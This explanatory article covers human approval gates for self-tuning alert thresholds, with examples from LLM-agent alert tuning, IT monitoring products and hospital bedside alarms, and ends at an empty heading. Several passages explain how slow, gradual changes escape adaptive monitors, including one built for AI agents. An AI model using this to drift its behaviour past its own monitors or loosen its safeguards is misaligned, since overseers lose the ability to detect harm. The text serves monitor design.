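# Human approval gates for monitors that propose changes to their own alert thresholds

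## What a self-tuning monitor does and why its changes may need approval

A monitoring system checks measurements or events against rules and raises an alert when one meets a rule's condition. Most conditions set a threshold for the alert, such as processor use above 80%, blood oxygen below 90% or a cash transfer above some sum. People have traditionally picked these values by hand. A self-tuning monitor computes new thresholds from its own data, mostly its past alerts and how people responded to them, and either proposes the new values or applies them. Where a wrong value could allow serious harm, the organisation that runs the monitor may add an approval gate, which keeps a proposed change from taking effect until an authorised person accepts it. Whether to require approval is a question for hospitals, chemical plants, banks and security teams, and now also for people working with AI agents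 that can propose changes to their own safeguards.

A monitor can make two kinds of errors: false alarms, which are alerts when nothing was wrong, and misses, which are harmful events that raised no alert. Sensitivity is the share of harmful events that raise an alert, so a monitor that catches 90 of 100 has a sensitivity of 90%. Loosening a monitor means changing it so that it alerts on less, and tightening means the reverse. Loosening can mean raising or lowering the threshold. A processor alert gets looser when its threshold rises from 40% to 60%, while a low-oxygen alarm gets looser when its threshold falls. Loosening usually reduces false alarms but increases misses.

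Much of the daily pressure is to loosen thresholds, because harmful events are rare and false alarms are common. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement at one large organisation in which only about 0.01% of daily security alerts were linked to a real attack. Analysts who face so many false alarms start to skim by severity or write blanket suppression rules. But a missed attack can do far more harm than a false alarm, because the damage has no fixed upper limit, while a false alarm takes up some of an analyst's time.

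### One tuning cycle

*AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a tuning cycle at a large internet company, referred to as Company-X. The company had more than 200,000 alert rules across about 200 systems, including 59,607 in one system. Engineers had written the rules by hand, often with fixed thresholds, such as processor use above 40%, that ordinary fluctuations kept crossing. Some systems produced tens of thousands of alerts a day when nothing had failed.

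The cycle starts with a statistical model that sorts past alerts into noise and critical alerts. The model adds an artificial alert that fires every minute and labels as noise any real alert whose pattern is close enough to the artificial one. Every 30 minutes by default, a set of language-model agents (programs that each use a large language model for one part of the job) takes the alerts that a rule produced, looks for clusters and regular timing among the noise, retrieves the company's documents about the rule and drafts a revision. A draft might raise the processor threshold from 40% to 60%, with the 95th percentile of the last 30 days' data as the rationale.

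Another agent then tests the draft against past alerts. The draft passes if it has no syntax errors, keeps every critical alert and brings the share of noise below 5%. Otherwise the agents revise it and try again, up to 30 times. If no draft passes, the old rule stays in force.

Drafts that pass go to the company's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, for a final decision. The engineers accepted 375 of 1,174 proposals, or 32%. The rate varied widely by type of change. Across the four services in the study, engineers accepted 158 of 194 proposals to remove duplicate rules but only 76 of 310 proposals to adjust a threshold, even though all 310 had passed the automated test. Yu and colleagues attribute the low acceptance of threshold changes to the risk that an adjusted threshold generalises too far. They report no follow-up on the rejected proposals, so it is unclear from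 their figures how many of the 234 rejected thresholds would have done harm.

Once a change is approved, it is activated and logged, and the old value is restored if the change turns out badly. CSF Tools' *CM-3* reproduces a general control for such changes from the security catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An organisation that follows the control reviews each proposed change, approves or disapproves it, documents the decision, implements what it approved and retains the records. For high-impact systems, an automated mechanism must also block the change until the designated approvals arrive, which makes the review a gate. Restoring the old value requires a copy of the old settings, which NIST's *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007) tells administrators to make before each update. If an authorised person had accepted those settings, the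 copy also serves as an approved baseline against which the organisation can compare the monitor's later settings.

### A worked example

This invented example shows what the alert record can reveal about a proposed threshold change. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 events a day, of which 100 are harmful. At the old threshold, it catches 90 harmful events and raises 999 false alarms (1% of the 99,900 harmless events). At a looser threshold, which flags fewer events, it would catch 70 harmful events and raise about 200 false alarms (0.2% of the harmless events).

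| Per day | Old threshold | Looser threshold | Does the alert record show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,089 | 270 | Yes |
| False alarms | 999 | 200 | Yes, after investigation |
| Harmful events caught | 90 | 70 | Yes, after investigation |
| Useful share of alerts | 8% | 26% | Yes, after investigation |
| Misses | 10 | 30 | No |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% | No |

Alerts fall by 75% and the share that are useful more than triples. Misses also triple, from 10 to 30, but the 20 extra misses do not appear in any alert record. The only visible warning sign is the drop in catches from 90 to 70, and a quiet week would produce the same drop.

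Whether the change is a good one depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm, which the table does not show. The change removes 799 false alarms and adds 20 misses, or one miss for every 40 false alarms avoided. If a false alarm takes ten minutes to clear, the change is worthwhile only where a miss does less harm than losing about seven hours of work. That may be true of a slow test server, but it is plainly not true of a cardiac arrest. Ndichu and colleagues report that security filters in production are typically allowed to wrongly suppress under 2% of malicious alerts. The looser threshold here would drop 20 of the 90 real alerts that used to come through, or 22%.

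Before the monitor loosens its threshold, the 20 events at stake still raise alerts. If people have investigated those alerts and marked them correctly, someone can replay the record at the new threshold and count exactly what the organisation would lose. After the change, events of the same kind raise no alerts, so approval is the last good opportunity to measure the loss from the alert record. Tightening too far is easier to detect afterwards, because people investigate the extra alerts and can see within days that the threshold is too tight.

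However, a replay covers only what happened in the period it replays. Each dataset in the Company-X evaluation spanned nine days. A fault that occurs once a year has about a 1 in 40 chance of falling within a nine-day period, so a proposal could keep every critical alert in the dataset and still remove the only warning of that fault.

### Four reasons for a gate, and how far each goes

There are four arguments for a gate, some stronger than others. The most technical is that a monitor's records include its false alarms but not its misses. Researchers in several fields have run into this problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting acute heart disease from electrocardiograms, cites work by Begg and Greenes (1983) on verification bias, which arises when only selected patients get the definitive test and their results are used to estimate a diagnostic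 test's accuracy for everyone. The paper also credits Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) with formalising the wider problem of selective labels in machine learning, where an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. Online learning theorists call a close relative "apple tasting", because only a bite reveals a bad apple. In the version in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022), the learning algorithm receives the true label only for cases it flagged, so some of its errors are never discovered.

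*Streaming Anomaly Detection* (2023) analyses a model system in which certain algorithms start from wrongly estimated parameters. Their errors fall as feedback accumulates if they can inspect cases of every class, but may rise dramatically if they can inspect cases of only one. A monitor that tunes itself solely on its own alerts is in a similar position, so it could also get worse as it learns.

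This reasoning is sound, but it supports human approval less directly than it seems to, because a person who studies the same alert record has the same blind spot. The approver needs information from outside the record, such as incident reports, patient outcomes or below-threshold sampling, which means reviewing some events that raised no alert, as banks do. Company-X's four datasets came with 618 recorded incidents, because people notice when an online game stops working. People don't notice money laundering or quiet network intrusions in the same way.

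A second worry is that one system both makes the change and evaluates it. At Company-X, the model that labels alerts as noise also supplies the labels that the testing agent uses to decide whether noise has fallen far enough. A real fault that has gone unrepaired for weeks can trigger alerts as steadily as noise does, and a model that associates steadiness with noise may mislabel it. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of neurological prognosis, describes the general problem that a model's score on cases with observed outcomes can be a biased guide to its performance on the rest. For those remaining cases, the study uses experts' guesses about what would have happened, which it acknowledges are imperfect. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) recommends validating thresholds on data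 from a later period than the one used to set them and checking any recalibration against task outcomes or expert judgment.

This too needs an independent check, and people do not automatically provide one. The security company Ping Identity tells users who adjust thresholds in one of its products to see whether false positives have fallen and to keep adjusting until the problem is gone. A threshold so loose that it never fired would pass that test. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes a subtler bias in manual tuning. When people keep adjusting a monitor to match reviewers' expectations, it often ends up catching only the kinds of anomaly that reviewers already know. A set of labelled events that the tuning system never used would provide a better check than a busy colleague with a dashboard, and a colleague who had the labelled set would provide the best one.

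Accountability is a separate reason to require approval, because someone must answer for each change even if every proposal were correct. Yu and colleagues justify their final approval step by "operational trust and accountability", and *ClinGuard* (2026), a governance framework for clinical AI, has a fixed rule that every pathway must name an accountable owner. An approval gate records who approved a change, when and why. But an organisation could instead hold one person responsible for the whole tuning system, without requiring a signature on each threshold. The value of a signature depends on the information the approver has. An approver who sees the first four rows of the table above but not the last two becomes answerable for a downside they could not see. Approvers may also start accepting proposals out of habit.

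The remaining argument is that a wrongly loosened threshold may go unnoticed until harm has occurred. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of how software teams respond to incidents, found that teams add, remove and retune monitors when they review past incidents, so corrections tend to come after the damage. It also found that monitoring tools appear to be tested and monitored less than the systems they serve. In the public-health case, reviewers who saw few alerts could not tell whether the day was calm or the thresholds were wrong, and they grew less engaged as a result. Being able to roll back a change gives little protection here, because someone has to notice the problem first.

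This is the strongest of the four arguments, though it applies only to loosening thresholds and matters most where the harm is hard to undo. It also applies to threshold drift, in which changes that each look acceptable add up to a shift in what a monitor alerts on. Thresholds that follow the data are prone to this. Security monitors also face attackers. Ndichu and colleagues conclude that the field still lacks a formal, auditable way to adjust detector settings based on the outcomes of past alerts without gradually suppressing too much or creating blind spots that an attacker controls.

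Even so, an organisation can discover a bad change early without requiring approval in advance. It can keep the old threshold running silently beside the new one for a few weeks and have people check some of the events on which the two disagree. In the worked example, they disagree on 819 events a day, 20 of them harmful. A daily sample of 50 would turn up about one harmful event, so the organisation would know within a week that it was missing real cases.

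### Three ways to divide the work

In the oldest arrangement, a person sets every threshold. Oracle's *About the Threshold Manager*, documentation for alert-generating software, defines a threshold as a parameter that a user can adjust, and the user can also specify the range within which it may move. Software teams worked much the same way in 2020, when *Failures and Fixes* described tuning as continual and largely manual. This approach scales poorly because nobody revisits 59,607 rules by hand.

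Alternatively, the system proposes a change and a person approves it, as with rule changes at Company-X. The system does the statistics, and the engineer adds facts missing from the alert record, such as a migration next month or a customer who cannot tolerate an outage.

The most automated of the three lets the system change a setting without new approval, as long as the value stays within an approved range. For example, an organisation might approve any processor threshold between 40% and 60% and require a new decision only outside that range. The approver then judges the range instead of each value. The system may settle at the loosest permitted point and stay there, so the range is acceptable only if the sensitivity at that point is acceptable.

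Real designs don't separate these categories cleanly. *ClinGuard* distinguishes fixed rules from settings such as deviation limits, which may vary within a declared range. Its registry rejects any value outside that range, and even changes inside it need approval from a safety and operations board. Ping Identity's product generates thresholds that take effect without prior approval, but a user can override them afterwards.

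An organisation can also run several arrangements at once, which makes it easy to overestimate what a gate covers. Company-X's engineers decide on every rule change, but the noise model filters live alerts without approval and removes roughly 95% of them before an engineer sees them. On one gaming platform, the filter scored 0.92 out of 1 for critical alerts, on a measure that combines the share of critical alerts it keeps with the share of kept alerts that are critical. That score is good but not perfect, and requiring approval for rule changes does not stop the filter from removing a critical alert.

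### What a gate costs

Waiting for approval can do harm, and the amount depends on the direction of the change. In the worked example, waiting a week to make a justified loosening means about 5,600 unnecessary false alarms, while waiting a week to return from the looser threshold to the old one means 140 extra misses. A gate that treats both directions alike can therefore cause some of the harm it exists to prevent. Change-control rules make some allowance for urgency. The NIST control that CSF Tools reproduces uses software to highlight proposals still undecided after a set time, and Tarleton State University's local version, *CM-3*, provides for emergency changes and exceptions.

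Slow approval also leaves stale thresholds in place while traffic, patients or customers change. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) proposes recalibrating on a regular schedule and after every major system change, and documenting tolerances for false positives and false negatives. Written tolerances would give the approver in the worked example the missing basis for weighing false alarms against misses. The paper also proposes recording the number of "false-negative alerts", which is harder to follow because a miss leaves no alert to count.

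An approval gate also takes up reviewers' time. At Company-X, engineers were so busy with live incidents that they seldom revised rules, and a gate requires these same engineers to review proposals. If each review took ten minutes, the 1,174 proposals in the study would take about 196 hours, nearly five working weeks, and reviewers would reject two in three. The benefit can still be large. On the gaming platform, engineers adopted nearly 100 of some 300 proposals, and Yu and colleagues report that the refinements eliminate more than 50,000 false alarms a day. They give no corresponding figure for misses.

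## Thresholds that follow the data in IT monitoring

Companies that sell IT monitoring software often leave the approval gate to the customer. They offer adaptive thresholds, which the software recalculates from recent measurements to follow the system's normal behaviour. The new values usually take effect automatically, though some products let customers review them first. Microsoft has had adaptive thresholds in Azure Monitor since at least 2022. In June, *Redmond Dispatch* (2026) reported that the company had extended them to alerts that search system logs, at no extra charge.

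O'Reilly's *Practical Anomaly Detection for Monitoring* lists the usual reasons for wanting thresholds that follow the data. Machines differ, so a fixed value that suits one server is wrong for the next. Workloads change, so someone has to keep revising the values. A fixed value can also raise false alarms at some times of the day or week and miss problems at others.

### Where a person comes in

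Splunk's IT Service Intelligence (ITSI) tracks measures such as processor use and error counts. When adaptive thresholds are on, the software sorts the last seven days of data into blocks by time of day and calculates new thresholds for each block every midnight. According to Splunk's *Create adaptive KPI thresholds in ITSI*, the purpose is to keep gradual changes in behaviour from triggering false alerts. Someone with the right permission must turn the feature on, but nobody approves the nightly values. Splunk's *Configure KPI thresholds with machine learning in ITSI* describes an option to request recommended thresholds and choose whether they keep updating (the default) or stay fixed.

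LogicMonitor, a competing product, requires even less work from its users. Its thresholds can start working after five hours of data, draw on up to 15 days of history and need no ongoing tuning, according to the company's *Dynamic Thresholds for Datapoints*. The company gives the example of servers that an organisation deliberately runs at 90% of processor capacity. A standard fixed threshold of about 80% would raise constant false alarms, while an adaptive one stays quiet. That is the right result when the load is intentional, but a fault that pushed the servers to 90% would produce the same measurements.

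ThousandEyes, Cisco's network-monitoring service, has something closer to an approval gate. *Alert Optimizations* explains that the service looks for hand-set alert rules that repeatedly fire and clear in quick succession, then recommends a change. The change takes effect only when a user with permission to edit alert rules selects "Apply Changes". The user can also dismiss the recommendation or reject it permanently.

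However, the service makes only one type of recommendation, to switch the rule to adaptive alerting. By accepting it, the customer approves a method of setting thresholds, and later threshold changes need no further approval. ThousandEyes runs its tests from many software probes and uses the average share of probes that report anomalies as a baseline. In an example from ThousandEyes' *Adaptive Alert Detection*, the average rises from 20% to 30%, and 30% becomes the new baseline. The calculation counts anomalies whether or not the model confirmed a real issue behind them. ThousandEyes presents this as a protection against bias, and it does stop the model from learning from its own conclusions, but it also lets a persistent fault become part of the baseline.

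Lumar's software crawls websites to find faults. According to Lumar's *Smart Alerts*, users can accept all new thresholds automatically, review them all, or accept changes automatically in one direction and review them in the other. Suppose an alert fires when a crawl finds 100 or more broken pages. If five crawls in a row stay below 100 and the highest count is 45, Lumar proposes 46, which tightens the alert. If a later crawl finds 60, the alert fires and Lumar proposes 61, so that the user is alerted again only if the problem gets worse.

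A Lumar customer can therefore let the software tighten thresholds automatically and require human approval only for loosening them, where a mistake is harder to notice. Lumar's formula also makes it hard for thresholds to drift unnoticed, because it loosens a threshold only after an alert has fired. Adaptive thresholds in the other products can loosen without an alert.

### What the approver sees

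Splunk gives an approver the most information. Its recommendations come with a written explanation and a chart of past data that shows where the current and proposed thresholds would have raised alerts. Splunk tells users to apply the change only if the chart fits their expectations of normal and abnormal behaviour. Its more specific advice, like Ping Identity's, covers only false alarms. Splunk treats few alerts during periods known to be normal as a sign of good thresholds, and many as a sign of bad ones. An approver can also check for misses by finding the dates of real incidents on the chart and seeing whether the proposed thresholds would still have caught them.

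Other previews cover much less. Microsoft's preview for log search alerts covers at most two days, and only six hours for a rule that runs every five minutes. Neither is long enough to show a weekly cycle or a slow trend. New Relic's *Anomaly detection* describes alert conditions that can each monitor up to 20,000 signals, with a separate baseline for each signal. The preview chart shows at most 500 signals and omits the threshold bands when it shows more than one. A user can inspect signals one at a time but will probably approve most of the thresholds without seeing them. New Relic records the predicted and actual values at every evaluation, so a team can check afterwards how a threshold performed.

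ThousandEyes shows a card with the reason for its recommendation and a banner that can advertise up to 80% less alert noise. Its documentation does not mention any estimate of how many more problems the alerts would miss.

### How a slow rise escapes an adaptive threshold

Splunk itself warns that adaptive thresholds can hide a developing problem. In its example, a system normally uses 60% of its processor capacity. As usage creeps up to 70%, 80%, and then 90%, the threshold rises with it, so no alert fires. Eventually the software treats 95% as normal, which leaves no room for a sudden spike in demand.

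A simple model shows why this happens. Suppose a monitor keeps a running average, *m*, of processor use. Each day it takes the new reading, *x*, and moves the average a fixed fraction, λ, of the way towards it:

new *m* = old *m* + λ(*x* − old *m*)

The alert fires when the gap *g*, the amount by which *x* exceeds the previous day's *m*, is larger than a set margin. Each daily update closes a fraction λ of the gap, and if use rises steadily by *r* points a day, the next reading adds *r* points back. The next day's gap is therefore (1 − λ)*g* + *r*. The gap stops growing when the amount closed equals the amount added, λ*g* = *r*, so it levels off at *g* = *r*/λ.

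If use was steady before the rise began, the gap grows toward *r*/λ but never exceeds it, so the alert can fire only if *r*/λ is greater than the margin. A rise slower than λ times the margin never triggers the alert, however long it lasts.

With λ = 0.1 and a margin of 10 points, the limit is 1 point a day. The table shows a rise of 0.75 points a day, for which the gap never exceeds 7.5 points.

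| Day | Processor use | Adaptive threshold | Adaptive alert? | Fixed 70% alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 70.0% | No | No |
| 10 | 67.5% | 72.6% | No | No |
| 14 | 70.5% | 74.7% | No | Yes |
| 20 | 75.0% | 78.4% | No | Yes |
| 30 | 82.5% | 85.3% | No | Yes |
| 40 | 90.0% | 92.6% | No | Yes |

Processor use rises from 60% to 90% in 40 days without triggering the adaptive alert, while an alert with a fixed limit of 70% fires on day 14. If the rise continues, the adaptive threshold passes 100% on day 50. After that, no reading can trigger the alert, because processor use cannot exceed 100%.

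The same monitor responds well to faster changes. If use jumped from 60% to 90% overnight, the alert would fire at once, and a rise of 1.5 points a day would trigger it on day 11, at 76.5%. Microsoft similarly warns its customers that its dynamic thresholds are good at detecting significant deviations, but that slow changes probably won't trigger an alert.

A smaller λ would catch slower rises, but the monitor would also take longer to adapt to legitimate changes, because the average follows legitimate and harmful changes at the same rate. With λ = 0.02, the limit falls from 1 point a day to 0.2. If the company moves a new service onto the machine and use rises permanently by 20 points, the monitor raises alerts for 35 days before the average catches up, compared with seven days at λ = 0.1.

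Commercial products use more elaborate calculations, but averaging over a recent window has the same weakness. During a steady rise, the average of the previous seven days lags the current value by four days' increase. A threshold set 10 points above that average would miss any rise of up to 2.5 points a day, so use could go from 60% to 90% in 12 days without an alert. Splunk's actual limits depend on the statistical method the user selects and on how much the data vary.

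Some designs make a slow rise even harder to detect. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) uses the running-average formula in a monitor for AI agents, but first rescales each measurement by its own recent mean and standard deviation. A measurement that climbs steadily settles at a constant rescaled value, however fast it climbs. The gap between that value and its running average then shrinks to zero.

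Long outages can distort adaptive thresholds too. In the model above, five days at 100% would raise the average from 60% to about 76% and the threshold from 70% to 86%. Azure Monitor customers had a version of this problem until Microsoft's *Generally available* (2022) announced that the service would recognise prolonged outages and leave them out of its calculations. Splunk offers a similar option to exclude outliers. These features help after a sudden failure, but a slow rise produces no outliers to exclude, since each day's reading is close to the last. Anyone who can influence the measurements could exploit this by changing them slowly enough for an adaptive detector to adjust to each change.

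### Detecting the drift

Splunk added a separate check for this problem, called drift detection, and lists it among the new features of ITSI version 4.20. According to Splunk's *Observability*, drift detection trains on at least 90 days of data, while the adaptive thresholds it checks train on at most 60. The difference matters because even a long window can miss a slow rise. A 60-day average with a 10-point margin would catch the 0.75-point daily rise on day 16, but it would miss a rise of 0.3 points a day, which takes 100 days to go from 60% to 90%.

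Splunk's *Monitor KPI data drift in ITSI* explains that an administrator sets up the check by choosing how far back to look, whether to analyse the average, maximum, minimum or sum, and by what percentage the measure may deviate from a baseline. A preview shows when those settings would have detected drift. The software distinguishes gradual drift, which builds up over several weeks, from rapid drift, a sustained change over a short period. With a baseline of 60% and a tolerance of 20%, processor use in the example would leave the permitted band on day 17, when it passes 72%. A tool that looks for trends over months might report it later.

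When the software finds drift, it raises a separate alert and shows how far the measure has moved from the original baseline. A person then has to decide whether the system's normal behaviour has changed or a problem is developing. This review happens after the adaptive threshold has moved, and the threshold keeps moving while the person investigates.

Splunk's interface also makes it easy to accept the drift, because a button beside the list of drifting measures generates new threshold recommendations. If the user analyses only recent data, those recommendations will treat the higher level as normal. Anyone who uses the button should first find out why the measure moved.

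### Ceilings and caps

A fixed ceiling guards against the drift more directly. The adaptive threshold can still move, but a second alert fires whenever the measure passes a set value. The 70% limit in the table is strict enough to cause false alarms on a busy day. A ceiling of 85% would cause fewer and would still fire on day 34, with more than 14% of capacity left. New Relic recommends fixed thresholds for hard capacity limits such as disk space and memory, for contractual targets such as a response time under two seconds, and for failures where any occurrence matters. It recommends adaptive thresholds for measures with daily or weekly cycles.

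Many measures, such as the number of log-ins per hour, have no natural ceiling. For these, an organisation can cap how far the threshold may move from its approved baseline, which in effect creates an approved range. Suppose the approved average is 60% and the running average may move at most 5 points from it without a new approval. The threshold then stops at 75%, and the alert fires on day 21.

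The cap has to limit total distance from the baseline rather than the size of each change. The average never moves by more than 0.75 points in a day, so a daily limit of 1 point would never take effect. The baseline must also stay fixed until someone deliberately replaces it. Even then, an approver who accepts a slightly higher baseline every few weeks can recreate the drift by hand. The same happens with exclusions in security rules, and repeated statistical tests can let drift through in medical AI.

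A ceiling also fails if the adaptive threshold can silence it. APMdigest's *LogicMonitor Enhances LM Intelligence AIOps Early Warning System* reports that LogicMonitor's dynamic thresholds reduce noise by silencing fixed-threshold alerts when a reading falls within the expected range. In the worked example, 90% is within the expected range on day 40, so such suppression would remove the only alert that works. Tej Redkar, then LogicMonitor's chief product officer, said fixed thresholds that are "tuned well" still take precedence over dynamic ones. LogicMonitor's settings let users choose which alerts the dynamic thresholds trigger and which they suppress, and a user who depends on a ceiling should make sure nothing suppresses it.

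### The case for having no gate

The best argument against a gate is the number of thresholds. LogicMonitor advertises that its dynamic thresholds work equally well for 10 metrics or 10,000. If software recalculated 10,000 thresholds every night and each took one minute to review, a gate would require 167 hours of work a day, or about 21 full-time reviewers. Their reviews would also achieve little. In the worked example, each of the 40 daily changes raises the threshold by less than a point, so a sensible reviewer who saw only that day's change would approve every one.

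Seasonal patterns make manual approval even less practical. LogicMonitor gives the example of a load balancer, a device that spreads traffic across servers, which is busy on weekdays and quiet at weekends. Its thresholds should change with the day and the hour, which is too often for anyone to approve each change. Dynatrace, another monitoring company, recommends a seasonal baseline for measures that depend on human activity, and auto-adaptive thresholds for those whose normal behaviour drifts gradually.

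Some evidence supports giving time-based changes more scrutiny than this. At Company-X, engineers accepted only 30 of 285 proposals to add time conditions to alert rules, such as ignoring a daily spike. Yu and colleagues attribute the low rate to the risk of error where workloads vary. Those proposals came from a language model and were for permanent rule changes, so the result does not transfer directly to a statistical baseline that updates every night. But it suggests that engineers who know a system often distrust a pattern that software has found in its history.

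Errors in IT monitoring also often do little lasting harm. If a threshold on a web server becomes too loose, users may notice slow pages, other alerts may fire, and LogicMonitor lets an administrator restore the previous thresholds with a click. Sometimes too many alerts are the more urgent problem. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, an older chapter from Google's guide to running large services, describes how the team that ran Bigtable, a Google database, once had so many alerts that it temporarily relaxed its performance target and turned off email alerts to give engineers time to fix the underlying faults. The team knew what it was loosening and why, and meant the change to be temporary, whereas an adaptive threshold adjusts without that knowledge or intent.

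Google's chapter "Monitoring Distributed Systems" says that its teams avoid "magic" systems that try to learn thresholds, except for simple rules that detect unexpected changes in user traffic. They prefer a small number of simple alerts about symptoms that users experience, such as errors and slow responses, over alerts about every possible cause. An organisation that does this has far fewer thresholds, which weakens the argument that there are too many to manage by hand. Even so, a Google team of 10 to 12 engineers typically had one or two people whose main job was monitoring.

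The case against approving each new threshold value is convincing for most IT measures, but much weaker for those where a slow rise ends in permanent damage. Splunk describes disk use that grows over several weeks while adaptive thresholds adjust to it every day, until the disk has problems and the company may lose data. One fixed ceiling would prevent that, and a person would need to approve only changes to the ceiling, which should be rare.

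## Alarm limit advice on hospital bedside monitors

A wrong threshold can do more harm on a bedside monitor than on most IT systems, because the patient may need help within minutes. Clinicians call these thresholds alarm limits, and nurses can change many of them at the bedside. Alarm Advisor, a feature of Philips' IntelliVue monitors, notifies nurses when a limit may be worth changing, and they decide whether to change it.

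Philips sells the feature as a remedy for alarm fatigue. According to the Joint Commission's *Alarm system safety* (2013), some hospital units produce several hundred alarm signals per patient per day. Many need no response, and staff become desensitised to the sound. The Commission, which accredits US hospitals, received 98 reports of alarm-related events from January 2009 to June 2012, and 80 of those events ended in a patient's death. Desensitised staff may ignore alarms, turn down the volume, switch alarms off or move limits outside the safe range. This complicates bedside approval, because the nurse who decides whether to loosen a limit also has to listen to the alarm.

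### What Alarm Advisor suggests

According to Philips' *Instructions for Use IntelliVue Patient Monitor MX100/X3*, the hospital chooses a time window between 30 minutes and 12 hours and sets two triggers. One is the number of times staff silence the same alarm in that window, which detects readings that hover around a limit. The other is the share of the window that the reading spends beyond the limit, which detects long violations. In the manual's example, the window is 60 minutes and the triggers are staff silencing the alarm five times or the reading being beyond the limit more than 50% of the time. The feature covers medium-priority alarms for heart rate, breathing rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure and extra heartbeats, but not high-priority alarms such as those for extreme heart rates.

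Once a trigger is met, a window normally opens the next time someone silences the alarm at the bedside. Silencing it from outside the room adds to the count but does not open the window, so whoever sees the advice is standing next to the patient. For a high oxygen alarm, the standard message gives the number of silences, followed by "Check patient. If acceptable, consider adjusting the high limit." The hospital can reword the advice or remove it.

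The message does not propose a number. The nurse tries out values with the arrow keys, and a chart of recent readings shows how much of the time the readings were beyond each value. The new limit takes effect when the nurse presses "Apply". Closing the window leaves the old limit in force.

Alarm Advisor never computes a threshold, so it is not quite a self-tuning monitor. AutoLimits, another function on the same monitors, computes limits from only the last 12 seconds of readings. A clinician can preview the limits for one measurement before accepting them, or apply wide limits to every measurement with a single key. If a reading is already outside the normal range, AutoLimits does not calculate a limit for it, and a clinician has to set one by hand.

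Alarm Advisor's prompts tend to favour looser limits, because both triggers depend on an alarm that has fired. If a limit is so loose that the alarm never sounds, there is nothing to count and no prompt appears. Philips' *Alarm Advisor* (2023), a sales leaflet, describes the feature's purpose as alerting clinicians when thresholds may be "too sensitive". The feature has no equivalent alert for thresholds that are not sensitive enough.

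It is also easy to confuse the two directions. In the manual's example, a high oxygen alarm with a limit of 93% has gone off repeatedly, and the manual suggests lowering the limit to 90%. That would cause more alarms, and a nurse who did it would see the shaded area on the chart grow. The instruction was probably meant for a low oxygen alarm.

### The evidence from Yale

Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018) ran the main test of the software, reported in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*. They studied a 56-bed medical intensive care unit with 130 nurses at Yale New Haven Hospital. They collected two months of alarm data, had Philips staff install the software and train the nurses, waited two months, then collected another two months of data. The software offered advice on a limit when, within 30 minutes, the alarm was silenced five times or the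 reading was beyond the limit more than 20% of the time.

| Medium-priority alarms | Per bed-hour, before | Per bed-hour, after | Change in number | Change in duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 1.00 | 0.91 | −9.3% | −7.8% |
| Breathing rate | 1.46 | 1.29 | −11.8% | −13.3% |
| Arterial pressure | 5.36 | 4.51 | −15.9% | −9.3% |
| Blood oxygen | 1.10 | 1.09 | −0.3% (not significant) | −0.7% (not significant) |
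| All four types | 3.82 | 3.64 | −4.7% | −6.0% |

The arterial pressure row counts only the hours in which a patient had a pressure sensor in an artery. Those hours rose from 1,822 to 3,021, which is one reason the combined reduction is smaller than those in three of the four types. High-priority alarms did not change significantly, and neither did the total time in alarm across both priorities, which was 8.2 minutes per bed-hour in each period.

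Alarms of the four types combined fell by about four per bed per day, from 92 to 87. Ruppel and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether the reductions were clinically important.

They offer several possible reasons why oxygen alarms did not change. The second period fell in flu season, and poor sensor signals may have caused false alarms that no change of limit would fix. The unit had also already lowered its default oxygen limit from 90% to 88% and extended the delay before the alarm sounds from 10 to 15 seconds, so nurses may have been unwilling to lower the limit further. If so, that is good for safety, because nurses resisted the prompt where the limit was already loose.

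Sixty-six nurses answered a survey before the change and 44 answered afterwards.

| Survey answer | Before | After | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms disturb my workflow | 66.7% | 45.5% | Yes |
| I spend at least 20% of my time on alarms that need no action | 63.6% | 41.9% | Yes |
| In the last four weeks, I sometimes or often saw an urgent alarm go unanswered | 43.9% | 25.0% | Yes |
| Monitors issue too many alarms | 68.2% | 54.5% | No |
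| I feel overwhelmed by alarms | 50.0% | 47.7% | No |
| I often or always adjust my patients' limits | 69.7% | 65.9% | No |

The median time spent on unnecessary alarms stayed at 20 minutes per patient per shift. Most nurses liked the software. Sixty-five percent said they had learned it quickly, 56% said it helped them set appropriate limits, and only one nurse said it had increased their alarm-related workload. But only 33% agreed that it reduced alarms that needed no action.

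Alarm Advisor is supposed to work by getting nurses to adjust limits, but the last row of the table shows that nurses did not report adjusting them more often. About 70% said they had rarely or never seen the window. Ruppel and colleagues had no record of how often the window appeared or whether anyone changed a limit in response, so they could not show that the software caused the reduction.

The study had no control group, and other explanations for the improvement are plausible. The second period was in winter, when patients were sicker (their mean score on a 15-point scale of consciousness was 12.31, compared with 12.80 before). Sicker patients move less, which causes fewer false alarms, and nurses may pay closer attention to these patients' alarm limits. The survey's response rate fell from 51% to 34%, and only 28 nurses answered both times, so some of the improvement may be due to differences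 in who replied.

Philips also paid for the study. One of its employees contributed to the design, and a consultant it paid analysed the alarm and patient data. Philips's involvement does not make the results wrong, and the paper reports its null results openly, but it makes independent replication more valuable than usual.

The larger gap is in the evidence on missed emergencies. The researchers reviewed deaths and resuscitations and found none linked to alarm management in either period. With 659 patients in the second period, that result rules out only rates above about 1 in 220 patients, which would be unacceptably high for a software feature. The researchers also could not separate true alarms from false ones, so some of the alarms that no longer sounded may have mattered. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, makes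 the general point that reducing alarms is not enough if important signals arrive late or staff have to watch patients more closely to compensate.

### What newer studies add

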